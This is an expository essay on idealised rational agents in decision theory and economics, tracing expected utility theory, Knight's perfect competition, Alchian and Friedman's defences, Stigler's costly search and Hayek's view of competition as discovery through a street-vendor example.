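# Ignorance, discovery and error in models of rational agents

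## What a fully informed, utility-maximising agent is

In economics and decision theory, a rational agent acts in ways that fit its beliefs and aims. In the strictest version of the idea, the agent is a perfect optimiser, which always takes the action with the highest expected utility and for which thinking takes no time or effort. Expected utility is the average value of an action's outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Theorists often also assume perfect information, meaning that the agent knows every fact relevant to its decision. No such agent is known to exist, but economists built much of the theory of markets on it, philosophers judge decisions against it, and some artificial intelligence researchers use it as a model of a very capable machine. John Stuart Mill's economic man, who desires wealth and judges well how to get it, was a precursor. The modern agent is a mathematical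 object with separate parts, and putting them together one at a time is the easiest way to see what the agent has to know.

### The parts of a decision

Each morning, a street vendor chooses to stock either umbrellas or sunglasses. These are the vendor's options. The vendor cannot control the weather, which decision theorists describe as two possible states of the world, rainy and dry. The option and the state together determine the outcome, which here is the day's profit.

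| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrellas | 100 | 20 |
| Sunglasses | 10 | 60 |

The philosopher Johanna Thoma traces the standard use of this kind of table to the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 theory. In the general version, *n* actions and *m* states combine into *n* × *m* outcomes. The states must be mutually exclusive and exhaustive, so that exactly one of them holds. To list every possible state, the vendor must have thought of everything that matters before the calculation starts.

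The vendor also needs preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) treats preferring one option to another as finding it more desirable or more worth choosing. These comparisons form a ranking if they meet two conditions. Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two options (indifference counts as a comparison). Transitivity requires that an agent who finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, also finds C at least as good as A. If the number of options is finite, these conditions guarantee a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred options. Utility in this sense does not measure pleasure, and it need not be selfish, so even a vendor who gives away every penny has a utility function.

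How demanding completeness is depends on what a preference is. Many economists identify preference with choice, and then completeness follows automatically, since the agent must end up choosing something. Most philosophers take preferences to be judgments that explain choices, and on that reading completeness is doubtful. The encyclopedia's example is a comparison between two more people learning to read and two more people living to the age of sixty, and it is hard to see why a rational person must have a view.

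### From rankings to expected utility

A ranking of outcomes is not enough to compare prospects that involve chance. Suppose one prospect offers even odds of outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, and another offers even odds of 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first looks better. But if the numbers represent only order, the 5 could just as well be a 10, which would raise the second prospect's average to 5 and make it look better. For the averages to be meaningful, utilities must represent the distances between outcomes as well as their order.

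Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used lotteries to measure how far apart a person's options are in preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the method with someone who likes a holiday in Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We offer this person either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until the two are equally attractive. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 0.75. The end points are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer. If we set Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok gets 4, and the numbers contain the same information. Because the end points are arbitrary, we also can't use the numbers to compare people, since one person's 0 may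 be a dull weekend and another's a calamity.

This takes for granted that people value a lottery at its expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed in 1944 that one can drop that assumption and start from four conditions on preferences between lotteries. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, puts them roughly as follows:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
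- Transitivity: the preferences contain no cycles.
- Continuity: small changes in probability produce no abrupt reversals of preference.
- Independence: mixing both lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them as it was.

Independence is the least obvious of these. Suppose you prefer lottery L to lottery M, and a coin toss will decide whether you get the lottery you pick or a fixed consolation prize. The toss and the prize are the same whichever lottery you pick, so they give you no reason to switch.

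The theorem is that for any agent whose preferences meet the four conditions there is a function *u* on outcomes such that

L is at least as good as M exactly when Σ L(ω)*u*(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)*u*(ω),

where ω runs over the outcomes and L(ω) is the probability that L gives to ω. The function is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. So the agent behaves as if it were maximising expected utility. The "as if" matters. The theorem is silent on whether any real person meets the conditions, and it does not require that anyone do sums. In the *Decision Theory* entry at Encyclopedia.com, expected utility is accordingly a way of assessing what a decision procedure delivers, and no procedure in its own right. A vendor with a good nose for the weather would qualify, provided the nose gave the right answer for every possible lottery. (The usual defence of the conditions is a coherence argument, to the effect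 that an agent who breaks them will accept trades that add up to a sure loss.)

### Probabilities from preferences

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's agent chooses between lotteries with known probabilities, but most decisions don't come with known probabilities. In the textbook chapter *Ramsey and Savage*, a roommate must choose between a bet on Duke winning a basketball final and a bet on a fair die coming up three or higher. The die bet has a known two-thirds chance of winning, but there is no such known chance for a Duke win or for rain.

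Savage started only from preferences between acts, the rows of the table, and derived both probabilities and utilities from them. For example, we can offer the vendor a prize of 50 and ask whether the vendor would rather receive it if it rains or if a fair die shows one or two. A vendor who prefers to bet on the die thinks the probability of rain is less than one in three. Repeating the question with devices that allow finer differences in odds narrows the vendor's probability of rain to a number, say 0.3. Savage assumed that the agent can divide the possibilities into ever smaller events and compare those, so he didn't need dice whose odds are known in advance.

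This method gives one consistent answer only if the agent's preferences meet certain conditions. An agent that prefers to bet on the die when the prize is 50 must also prefer it when the prize is 500. If two acts have the same result in some state, that state must not affect the choice between them. Savage called this the sure-thing principle. From these and a few more technical conditions, he proved that the agent acts as if it assigned a single probability to each event and a utility to each outcome, and maximised expected utility.

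A probability of this kind describes the vendor's beliefs rather than the weather. Two vendors looking at the same clouds may assign rain probabilities of 0.3 and 0.8, and both may fully meet Savage's standard. The original theory also requires the vendor to rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including a stock that earns 100 in the wet and 60 in the dry, which no supplier sells. Later work has weakened this requirement somewhat. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, Gaifman and Liu showed in 2018 that essentially the same result needs only two distinct constant acts, meaning acts with the same outcome in every state.

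### What a forecast is worth

Suppose now that the vendor cares about profit in simple proportion to its size, so that money can stand in for utility, and believes that rain has probability 0.3. Then

umbrellas: 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20 = 44
sunglasses: 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 60 = 45

and the vendor stocks sunglasses. It is a close thing. Umbrellas take the lead as soon as the probability of rain passes 4/13, which is just under 0.31.

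With foreknowledge of the weather, the vendor sells umbrellas on wet days and sunglasses on dry ones, and averages 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 60 = 72. That is 27 more than the average of 45 without a forecast, so 27 is the most the vendor should pay for a perfect forecast. An imperfect forecast is worth less. If the forecaster is right four times in five, whatever the weather, the four combinations of forecast and weather contribute 24, 2.8, 0.6 and 33.6 to the average of a vendor who follows the forecast. These add up to 61, so the forecast is worth 61 − 45 = 16.

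As Levine points out, an expected-utility maximiser values information only for what it helps the agent to do, so news that could not change the choice is worth nothing. Such an agent never has a reason to refuse free information, since it can always carry on as before. The calculation assumes that the vendor already knows every message the forecaster might send, and how likely each is in each kind of weather. Learning then means crossing out columns, or shifting weight between them, in a table that was complete from the start.

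The vendor can also be wrong about the chance of rain. If the true chance is 0.5, sunglasses bring in 35 on average and umbrellas would have brought in 60, so choosing sunglasses is an error that costs 25 a day. The choice was still correct given the vendor's beliefs, which put expected takings at 45 for sunglasses and 44 for umbrellas. Savage's conditions test whether choices fit beliefs, not whether those beliefs are accurate.

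### The market version

The vendor example so far includes only one agent and the weather. In a market, an agent's earnings also depend on what other people want, make and charge, so a fully informed agent must know much more. Perfect competition is the textbook model of a market with many fully informed traders, none of whom can affect the price. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Frank Knight (1921) openly acknowledged how much this model requires traders to know, and he considered their "practical omniscience" its chief simplification.

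Earlier in the book, Knight had set out the simplification in a numbered list of eleven assumptions about an imaginary society, several of which concern knowledge. The second is that people know what they want and "know absolutely the consequences of their acts". Nothing they do is "capricious or experimental", so no seller stocks umbrellas just to see how they sell. The fifth is that communication is perfect, continuous and costless, so every buyer always knows every seller's offers, and a good can have only one price. The ninth is that the given conditions never change. Knight's reason for including it is that in an unchanging world people would soon find out whatever affected their conduct, if they did not already know it.

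In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight calls the list a formidable array and insists that readers keep its artificiality in view. He used it to explain profit. In a society of this kind, competition brings selling prices down to costs and profit disappears, so the profits of real businesses must come from something the list leaves out. Knight thought this was ignorance of the future. Change alone could not explain profit, because people who foresaw every change would already have allowed for it in their prices.

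Knight then concedes that perfect competition does not require foresight of each particular event. People need only know all the possibilities and be able to measure the probability of each, because over many ventures the losses average out and become a fixed cost. A vendor who knows that three days in ten are wet can treat the losses from wet days rather like rent. On this view, perfect competition fails when there are possibilities that nobody has listed or whose probability nobody can measure.

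Knight defined competition without uncertainty to support his argument about uncertainty, but the definition was better received than the argument. Bhide reports in *Uncertainty and Enterprise* that Knight's student George Stigler thought the definition enormously influential and found the part on uncertainty short of substance. Lionel Robbins made Knight's book, *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit*, a basic text at the London School of Economics because it stated price theory clearly.

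*Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy* (Arrow and Debreu, 1954) gave the perfectly competitive economy its standard mathematical form. Léon Walras had described an economy as a set of simultaneous equations, with supply equal to demand in every market, but had not proved that the equations have a solution. Kenneth Arrow and Gerard Debreu proved that they do, under stated conditions. Their model has a finite number of goods, and the same article at a different place or date is a different good, so an umbrella at the station on Tuesday and an umbrella at the harbour on Friday are two goods. Each firm has a set of production plans it could carry out. Each consumer has a utility function over whole consumption plans, an initial stock of goods, and a share in the profits of firms.

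An equilibrium is a state in which everyone's plans fit together, so that nobody has reason to change theirs. In Arrow and Debreu's model, it is a list of prices, one for each good, none negative and not all zero, at which each firm makes the most profit it can, each consumer has the best plan they can afford, and no good is in excess demand, while any good in excess supply is free. The proof excludes increasing returns to scale. The first of its two theorems also assumes that every individual could start with some of every good to sell, which Arrow and Debreu call clearly unrealistic. The second theorem replaces that assumption with a milder condition about labour.

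In one respect, traders in this economy need to know less than those in Knight's. The vendor needs to know the prices and the vendor's own tastes, methods and plans, but not anyone else's. But the prices include those of goods for delivery at every future date, and the vendor must already know how to rank complete plans covering all those dates. Debreu added uncertainty in 1959 by including the state of the world in the description of a good, so that people can trade, for example, umbrellas to be delivered on Tuesday if it rains. Traders can then be unsure whether it will rain, as long as they all work from the same complete list of states.

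Arrow and Debreu prove that a consistent set of prices exists, but their proof does not explain how anyone would find it. They say that they do not investigate whether the equilibrium is unique or stable, and that studying stability would require an account of how a competitive market changes over time.

### Four ways of falling short

Knight sorted human errors by the stage at which they occur: people misperceive the present, misjudge what would happen if they did nothing, misjudge what their action will change, and then fail to carry out the action as they intended. To see what the theory of the perfect optimiser can and cannot represent, it is more useful to sort errors by what the agent is missing. The vendor can be missing four different things.

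The vendor may not know which state of the weather holds, and expected utility theory was made for this kind of uncertainty. The vendor can use it to work out what to choose without knowing the state, and how much knowing it would be worth. The theory also covers uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. Levine notes that an agent unsure how the world works can treat the unknown quantities as part of the hidden state and learn them over time. Suppose the vendor thinks that the chance of rain on any day is either 0.2 or 0.5, and gives the first twice the weight of the second. The average is 0.3, so the vendor stocks sunglasses. One wet day raises the weight on 0.5 from a third to five ninths, the probability of rain tomorrow becomes about 0.37, and the vendor switches to umbrellas. If the true chance is 0.5, the vendor has begun to correct the error that cost 25 a day.

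The vendor may also have all the evidence but not have worked out what it implies. Suppose the vendor has kept years of barometer readings in a notebook and remembers every one. It rained on half of the mornings with a reading like today's, but the vendor has never done the count, still believes 0.3, and loses 25 a day as a result. A perfect optimiser cannot make this mistake, because the theory assumes logical omniscience, meaning that an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. Adding columns for "the count comes to a half" and "the count comes to three tenths", as before, does not repair this, because given the notebook one of them is logically impossible and the laws of probability already assign it zero. Doing the count therefore has no value for a perfect optimiser, and the theory cannot be used to advise a real vendor on whether to spend the evening on it. The gap between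 the perfect optimiser and a real agent widens as problems get bigger, since even thirty days of wet or dry weather have more than a billion possible sequences. Levine counts the assumption of unbounded computing power as a serious drawback of the classical picture, because exact updating takes a great deal of computation and the number of possible futures grows exponentially.

Suppose the vendor arrives one morning to find the street closed, a possibility the vendor had never considered. Both stocks earn nothing. Theorists call this condition unawareness, and it differs from giving a possibility a low probability. Someone who gave a closure one chance in a hundred would have a column for it in the table and might pay a little to see the council's notices. This vendor would pay nothing, because the table has columns only for rain and dry weather, and the notices have no bearing on either.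 An economist who knows about road works can add the missing column, and expected utility theory then applies as usual. But the vendor can't use the theory to work out when the list of states is too short or what to add to it. Savage himself meant the theory only for what he called small worlds.

Last, the vendor's model may be wrong. Suppose the vendor is certain that each day's weather is independent of the day before, but rain actually follows a wet day with probability 0.65 and a dry day with probability 0.15. Over the long run three days in ten are wet, so the vendor's estimate settles on 0.3. That is the correct overall frequency, but the vendor stocks sunglasses every day and earns 45 on average, when stocking umbrellas after wet days and sunglasses after dry ones would earn a little over 58. Ten more years of records would not help, because updating by Bayes's rule only shifts probability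 among the hypotheses the vendor entertains, and the true one is not among them. Such a model is called misspecified. Levine gives a sharper example, a delivery drone whose map labels a highway as the customer's address. The drone's goal is harmless and its planning may be perfect, but it sets the pizza down in traffic because its map is wrong.

Expected utility theory represents only the first of these conditions as something that can happen to its agent. It assumes that the agent has finished reasoning and has overlooked no possibilities. Savage's conditions do not forbid a wrong model, but an agent who has one does not notice the error and cannot correct it within the theory. The four conditions are hard to tell apart from the outside, because a passer-by sees only someone selling sunglasses in the rain or standing with a full cart in front of a barrier.

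## The case for keeping the idealisation

Nobody who defends the perfect optimiser believes that real traders are like it. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1836 that no political economist "was ever so absurd" as to suppose so, and later defenders concede the same. They defend the idealisation as a method. Every theory leaves something out, so the question is whether an economist who leaves out ignorance can add it back later, or can leave it out for good because markets produce much the same results as informed people would.

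### One motive at a time

In an essay on method published in 1836 and reprinted in *Essays on Some Unsettled Questions of Political Economy* (1844), Mill drew an analogy with mechanics. A planet moves under a pull towards the sun and an impulse along its path, and astronomers could not explain its orbit until they knew the law of each. Mill thought that conduct in society works the same way. Several desires act on a person at once, and to predict their joint effect we must first know what each would produce alone. Political economists study the desire for wealth and two motives that always hold it back, dislike of work and a taste for immediate, expensive pleasures, and they ignore the rest.

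Mill thought economists could not learn the same things just by watching nations. To find out by experiment whether trade restrictions make a country poorer, they would need two countries alike in everything except trade policy, and they will never find such a pair. But anyone can observe what people want and how they try to get it, so economists can reason from those causes to their effects. The conclusions hold "in the abstract", like those of geometry, which people still use even though real lines have breadth.

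The economist then corrects the idealised result for the omitted factors, which Mill called disturbing causes and compared to friction. Engineers may at first deduct a rough amount from the frictionless result, but in time they learn the laws of friction and calculate the deduction. Disturbing causes also explain apparent exceptions. A rising balloon does not refute gravity, because gravity still pulls it down while the air pushes it up more strongly. A law of political economy therefore states a tendency, which other causes may mask.

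This defence is good, but it may protect the theory too well, because an economist can use it to blame any failed prediction on some other cause. Mill saw this danger and insisted on comparing predictions with what happened, since a discrepancy is often the only sign that the theorist has overlooked something. An economist who is puzzled by a current commercial event should conclude that either their facts or their theory is incomplete, and should not yet give advice.

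Mill's economic man involves a second simplification, which Mill defends far less. The man is "capable of judging of the comparative efficacy of means" for getting wealth. Later in the essay, he always gets the most wealth for the least labour and self-denial possible "in the existing state of knowledge". Mill does not say whether this means what the trader knows or the best that anyone knows, which are very different assumptions.

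Ignorance probably does not behave like friction, because it has no consistent direction. A love of leisure makes every vendor work less, and an economist might estimate by how much. But when two vendors want only money, the one who overestimates the chance of rain stocks umbrellas and the one who underestimates it stocks sunglasses. To correct for their ignorance, the economist has to find out what each of them believes. A century after Mill, Friedrich Hayek complained that economists had rejected economic man only to bring him back as someone close to omniscient.

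Mill himself later narrowed the scope he gave to the desire for wealth, at least on one reading. Historians of economics have disagreed about whether he thought this desire a universal law of human nature or a fact about Britain and America in his day. According to Gillig (2017), in *J.S. Mill and the Universality of the "Desire of Wealth"*, the two sides relied on different works. In the 1836 essay, Mill treated the desire as a cause at work everywhere. By the *System of Logic* of 1843, he was treating it as a product of the circumstances that form people's characters, and he later gave custom a larger role.

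### Selection instead of foresight

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, began by attacking the idealisation and ended by rescuing most of what economists did with it. When outcomes are uncertain, each action comes with a whole range of possible profits, and the ranges overlap. One action may have the higher average and the wider spread. To ask which of the two maximises profit is, Alchian wrote, nonsensical. One can ask which range of outcomes a firm prefers, but he regarded the search for a criterion as still unfinished. (Savage's theory appeared four years later.)

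So he tried assuming no foresight at all. Thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they have picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where the traffic will be, though no traveller planned anything. If the stations move to another road, the traffic moves too without anyone changing course, because different travellers can now keep going.

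Alchian applied this to wages. Suppose wages rise and every employer tells an interviewer that it has not changed the size of its workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour per unit of capital now have relatively lower costs, and more of them survive. The average firm comes to use less labour, as the textbook predicts, though no single firm has adjusted. On this account, the curves and calculations of price theory are the economist's tools, and traders need not know about them.

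Survival requires only a positive profit, not the maximum. Suppose that each street vendor in the earlier example, where rain tends to follow rain, trades by a fixed habit. Before rent, vendors who never change their stock average 44 or 45 a day, and those who sell umbrellas only after a wet day average a little over 58. If the rent is 40, everyone stays in business. If it is 50, only the vendors who switch stay, and an economist who had worked out the best policy would correctly predict how they behave. But the prediction depends on some vendors already having the habit of switching, because if none do, a rent of 50 puts them all out of business.

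Alchian knew this. He wrote that success comes from among the actions people actually try, not from a set of perfect ones. He then added imitation and trial and error to his example of random travellers, but doubted that either would lead firms to the optimum. A nearsighted grasshopper on a heap of rocks can climb to the top of its rock, but it might have to go down first to reach the top of the heap. And when conditions keep changing, a firm cannot tell whether its last move was better than the alternatives, because it never sees them under the same conditions. An economist who expects firms to converge on what perfect foresight would have chosen "may be pushing his luck too far".

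Long success does not show that a firm had foresight. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when its scores are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. Similarly, one cannot tell whether a firm that has lasted a century is wise or lucky without knowing how many firms started out.

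Economists with opposing views have since embraced Alchian's paper. *One analogy can hide another* (2009), a study of the paper's origins in Alchian's work on military systems at the RAND Corporation, notes that evolutionary economists admire it for reviving their approach, while mainstream economists value it as a defence of maximisation. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, combine the two views, arguing that firms cannot really maximise profit but that economists can model the survivors as if they did. Alchian's argument supports using such models to predict the direction in which an industry will move when wages or taxes change, but it gives much less reason to think that the survivors are close to the best possible.

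### Judging a model by its predictions

In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, Friedman (1953) used the selection argument with fewer reservations and combined it with a broader claim about science. He argued that the only relevant test of a hypothesis is whether its predictions agree with experience, and that the realism of its assumptions is not a separate test.

Friedman began with falling bodies. In a vacuum, a body dropped from rest falls ½*gt*² feet in *t* seconds, where *g* is about 32, so a fall of 64 feet takes two seconds. The formula works well for a compact ball dropped from a roof and very badly for a feather, though the air presses on both at about 15 pounds per square inch. Friedman called it foolish to ask, without further detail, whether 15 is close enough to zero, because the answer depends on what is falling, how accurate the result must be, and how much harder a better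 theory would be to use. The hypothesis includes a statement of where the formula works, and that statement is likely to change with experience.

Friedman supposed that the leaves of a tree are positioned as if each leaf knew the laws of optics and moved to get as much sun as it could. Leaves know nothing, but the hypothesis correctly predicts that they will generally be denser on the south side. Similarly, an expert billiard player makes shots as if working out the angles from formulas. Friedman argued that firms, over a wide range of circumstances, also behave as if they knew all their costs and the demand for their goods, and chose whatever brought the highest expected return. He thought that asking businesspeople how they set prices was a poor test of this hypothesis, much like asking eighty-year-olds why they have lived so long.

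Milton Friedman offered two kinds of evidence for the hypothesis that firms behave as if they maximise returns. The first is that a firm whose behaviour is far from maximising will tend to lose resources and close. The second, which he thought more important, is that economists have used the hypothesis countless times and it has not failed. He admitted that this record is extremely hard to document and did not document it, so readers have to take much of it on trust. His point about realism is stronger. A completely realistic theory of the wheat market would have to include the colour of the traders' eyes, so a critic who calls an assumption too unrealistic must have some idea of which omissions matter. Critics can find out by seeing how much the theory's predictions improve when it includes them.

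Friedman's example of the billiard player supports his argument less well than he allowed. Experts are good because they have played thousands of games on level tables. If a table had a slight hidden slope, a model that assumes they are fully informed would predict that they make shots they would actually miss. Practice and selection both need time and fairly steady conditions, so agents are most likely to behave *as if* fully informed in familiar situations.

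Friedman's example of cigarette makers shows that the usefulness of an idealisation depends on the question. To predict how a permanent increase in the federal cigarette tax will affect retail prices, he would treat the firms as perfect competitors selling an identical product. The same model gives the wrong answer for price control in the Second World War. Costs had risen while the law held prices down, so perfect competitors would have produced fewer cigarettes, but output rose substantially. Friedman's explanation was that each firm wanted to keep its market share and the prestige of its brand, especially as the excess-profits tax left the government bearing much of the cost. The model omits this motive because it treats the firms' products as identical.

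Friedman added that economists would doubtless have foreseen this. But to do so, they would have needed to know what the model leaves out and judge that the omission would matter this time. A record of correct predictions about taxes is not enough to make that judgment. Friedman partly conceded this when he wrote that the ability to tell which features of a case to disregard cannot be taught, only learned through experience.

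Commentators still disagree about what the essay means. The publisher's introduction to *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, a later collection named after it, calls the essay the most cited and most controversial work on method in twentieth-century economics. Hoyningen-Huene (2017), in *Revisiting Friedman's F53*, thinks readers have seriously misunderstood it. His own reading starts from the essay's references to ideal types, which are deliberately simplified cases not meant as descriptions.

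### Ignorance as a cost

Alchian and Friedman both leave the trader's ignorance out of the calculation. Stigler (1961), in *The Economics of Information*, included it, much as Mill had predicted scientists would do with friction. If information takes time and money to acquire, an optimiser can decide how much to acquire, as with anything else.

Stigler started from the fact that sellers charge different prices for the same thing. In February 1959, 27 Chicago dealers quoted between $2,350 and $2,515 for an identical Chevrolet, after an average amount of haggling. Bids to supply the federal government with anthracite in 1953 ran from $15.46 to $18.92 a ton. Some of the spread reflects differences in service, but Stigler took the rest as a measure of ignorance in the market, because nobody who knew every price would pay the higher ones.

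Now suppose that a buyer wants one unit, that prices are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that each quote costs 0.02 in time and trouble. The chance that a single quote is above some price *p* is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all of *n* quotes are above it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Adding up these chances over all prices from 0 to 1 gives the expected lowest price, 1/(*n* + 1). The buyer's total expected cost is then

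1/(*n* + 1) + 0.02*n*.

| Quotes | Expected lowest price | Cost of quotes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.02 | 0.520 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.04 | 0.373 |
| 4 | 0.200 | 0.08 | 0.280 |
| 5 | 0.167 | 0.10 | 0.267 |
| 6 | 0.143 | 0.12 | 0.263 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.14 | 0.265 |

The best number of quotes is six. The sixth lowers the expected price by 1/42, or about 0.024, which is more than a quote costs, but the seventh would lower it by only 1/56, or about 0.018, which is less. The buyer is therefore right to stop at six, even knowing that a cheaper seller probably exists. A buyer who wanted ten units would gain ten times as much from each reduction, and so would collect 21 quotes. For the same reason, Stigler expected people to search more for goods that take up more of their spending, and the prices of those goods to vary less.

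The approach explains many things that would not exist if everyone had perfect information. Advertising and specialised dealers reduce the cost of search. Medieval markets often banned trade in a good within a certain distance of the market, which brought buyers and sellers together. Tourists pay more than locals because they have no past searches to draw on. Price differences persist mainly because supply and demand keep changing, so what people have learned goes out of date. Stigler compared ignorance to "subzero weather". People can make the cold bearable by spending enough, but removing all its effects would be wasteful.

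The buyer in this model is still a perfect optimiser, who knows how prices are distributed and works out the best number of quotes for nothing. With that knowledge, the buyer can do even better by stopping early. At a price of 0.2, one more quote has a one-in-five chance of being lower, by 0.1 on average, and the expected saving of 0.02 exactly matches its cost. So the best rule is to take the first price of 0.2 or less. That requires five quotes on average and a price averaging 0.1, for a total of 0.2. (Taking the first option that meets a set standard is satisficing, but here the buyer can calculate the standard only because the distribution is known.)

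If the buyer has the distribution wrong, the calculation misleads. If prices actually lie between 0.4 and 0.6, for example, two quotes are best, and a buyer who collects six spends about 0.04 more than necessary. Stigler acknowledged that someone entering "a wholly new market" has no idea of the spread of prices, and so no idea how much to search, but he left that problem to others. He also set aside the quality of goods, which he thought harder to analyse. Of the four ways the vendor could fall short, Stigler's theory covers the first, not knowing which state holds, and includes the cost of finding out.

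### If prices revealed everything

Economists who modelled agents as informed optimisers then found a limit to how well informed a whole market of them could be. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) argued in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* that a competitive economy cannot always be in an equilibrium where prices leave no profit to arbitrageurs, the traders who look for mispriced assets. Finding mispriced assets is costly, and in such an equilibrium arbitrageurs would earn nothing for doing it.

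Suppose a share will turn out to be worth either 60 or 40, with equal chances, and an investor can find out which by doing research that costs 2. If nobody does the research, the share trades at 50. An investor who does it can buy a share worth 60 for 50, or sell a share worth 40 for 50, and makes 8 after costs. Other investors then do the research too, and their trading pushes the price towards the true value. But if the price reaches 60 or 40, an investor can learn the value from the price for free, and those who paid for the research have wasted their money. Investors then stop paying for research, the price stops reflecting the true value, and research becomes profitable again.

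Grossman and Stiglitz instead proposed an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", in which prices reflect only part of what informed traders know. In the example, the price must on average stay far enough from the true value for a researcher to earn back the 2 spent on research. It must also move for reasons unrelated to the research, such as owners selling shares to buy a house. Otherwise anyone who saw a price of 58 could work out that the share was worth 60.

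Prices can be a good guide to values despite the paradox. If research cost 0.1 instead of 2, the gap could shrink to about 0.1, and the assumption that prices reveal everything would be accurate enough for most purposes. But that assumption also implies that nobody does research, which is wrong however cheap research is.

### When the correction works

Whether an economist can leave ignorance out and correct for it later therefore depends on the question. The Chevrolet prices had a standard deviation of $42 around an average of $2,436, which is less than 2 per cent of the average. Someone estimating how a new tax would affect what people pay for cars could assume a single price and lose very little accuracy. Here ignorance is a disturbing cause of the kind Mill described, which slightly changes a result that other forces produce.

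Mill's method of correcting an idealised result works when the omitted factor modifies the result, but not when that factor produces it. His own comparison with friction illustrates both cases. An engineer can calculate how a sledge would slide without friction and then subtract the effect of friction. But people need friction to walk, so correcting a calculation of frictionless motion can't explain walking. Similarly, a market in which everyone already knows every price can't be the starting point for explaining why dealers advertise prices or why buyers visit more than one dealer, because it contains no price advertising or search to correct.

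Knight used his model of competition to explain profit, which he traced to the ignorance the model left out. A false model can be useful in this way, but someone has to keep track of what it omits. Stiglitz (2000) recalls that formal economic analyses concentrated on settings where information was effectively perfect, or at least did not model how people acquired it. Alchian had already objected to holding the state of knowledge constant, because much of what people do under uncertainty is meant to add to it.

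The omission also matters for policy. The standard theorem that competitive markets use resources efficiently rests on assumptions about information that economists made explicit only in the 1980s. According to Econlib, an online economics library, they showed that when information is costly, as it almost always is, government intervention could often make everyone better off if officials had the right incentives. That is a demanding condition, and officials would need information too. Still, once information has a cost, the theorem no longer guarantees efficiency, and no small adjustment to its conclusion restores the guarantee.

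It is hard to know in advance which kind of omission one has made. Mill warned that a person who has overlooked one cause may reason correctly from all the others "and only be the further wrong", and that a tidy argument makes the error harder to suspect. Rechecking the reasoning does not help, because the reasoning is sound. The best protection he could suggest was to study the question from the viewpoint of others who had looked into it, in case they had seen something he had missed. *On Liberty* later extended this idea from economists to everyone.

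## Hayek: competition as a way of finding things out

Stigler's car buyer has to pay for each quote but already knows how prices are spread. Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian economist who taught at the London School of Economics in the 1930s and 1940s, asked how people come to know such things. He answered that they learn them largely by competing, and that economists had overlooked this because everyone in their model of competition already has the knowledge. He reached this answer in stages, over four texts. The essays "Economics and Knowledge" (1937) and "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945) and the lecture "The Meaning of Competition" (1946) are all in his *Individualism and Economic Order* (1948). The fourth text is a lecture he gave in German in 1968, which Marcellus Snow translated as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek, 2002).

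### Data given to whom?

Economists call the facts they reason from "data", which is Latin for "things given". In 1937 Hayek complained that they rarely asked to whom the facts were given. In the theory of one person's choice, they are given to the person choosing. The street vendor's table lists the weather and the profits as the vendor believes them to be, and the conclusion about what to stock follows even if the table is wrong. Hayek called this part of economics the Pure Logic of Choice and thought its results were as certain as those of geometry.

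When economists went on to describe a whole market, they changed the meaning of "data" without noticing. They now used it for the real facts about tastes and techniques, as they wrote them down, and assumed that traders had the same facts in mind. But traders act on their beliefs, and much of what a trader needs to know is what other traders will do, which depends on what those traders believe.

Hayek's example was the building of houses. At any moment brickmakers, plumbers and others are producing materials for some number of houses, and future buyers are saving up. Suppose the brickmakers and the plumbers are both preparing for 100 houses and the buyers are saving for 100. Then everyone may be able to do as they planned, and there is equilibrium. A flood could still ruin the bricks, or an invention could change the number of bricks a house needs. Hayek called such events changes in the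 data. He measured change against what people expected, so it would also be a change in the data if the seasons stopped alternating and the weather stayed the same for ever. If instead the buyers are saving for only 80 houses, somebody's plans will fail even without such a change, because no course of events fits them all.

For Hayek, equilibrium means that people's foresight is correct in the sense that each expects the others to do what they intend to do, and all expect the same external events. Economists had been debating whether correct foresight is needed to reach equilibrium, and he replied that correct foresight is what defines it. Strictly, everyone has to be right, though he thought it might be useful to have a looser notion in which one brickmaker's excess cancels another's shortfall.

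It follows that "fully informed people will be in equilibrium" is true by definition, and we learn nothing about any market from it. The substantive claim is that markets *tend* towards equilibrium, meaning that people's expectations become more accurate as they trade, and this is a claim about how people learn. Hayek wrote that economists had avoided explaining this learning by assuming a perfect market in which everybody hears of every event at once. He complained in this context that economic man had come back as a "quasi-omniscient individual".

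Hayek did not think people's plans would come to match just because tastes and techniques stayed the same long enough for people to learn them. Each person's plans also depend on what others do, and others change their actions as they learn. Suppose the brickmakers respond to their unsold bricks by cutting production to enough for 80 houses, just as the buyers, having heard of the glut, start saving for 100. The surplus of bricks becomes a shortage, and nothing guarantees that such rounds of adjustment ever end.

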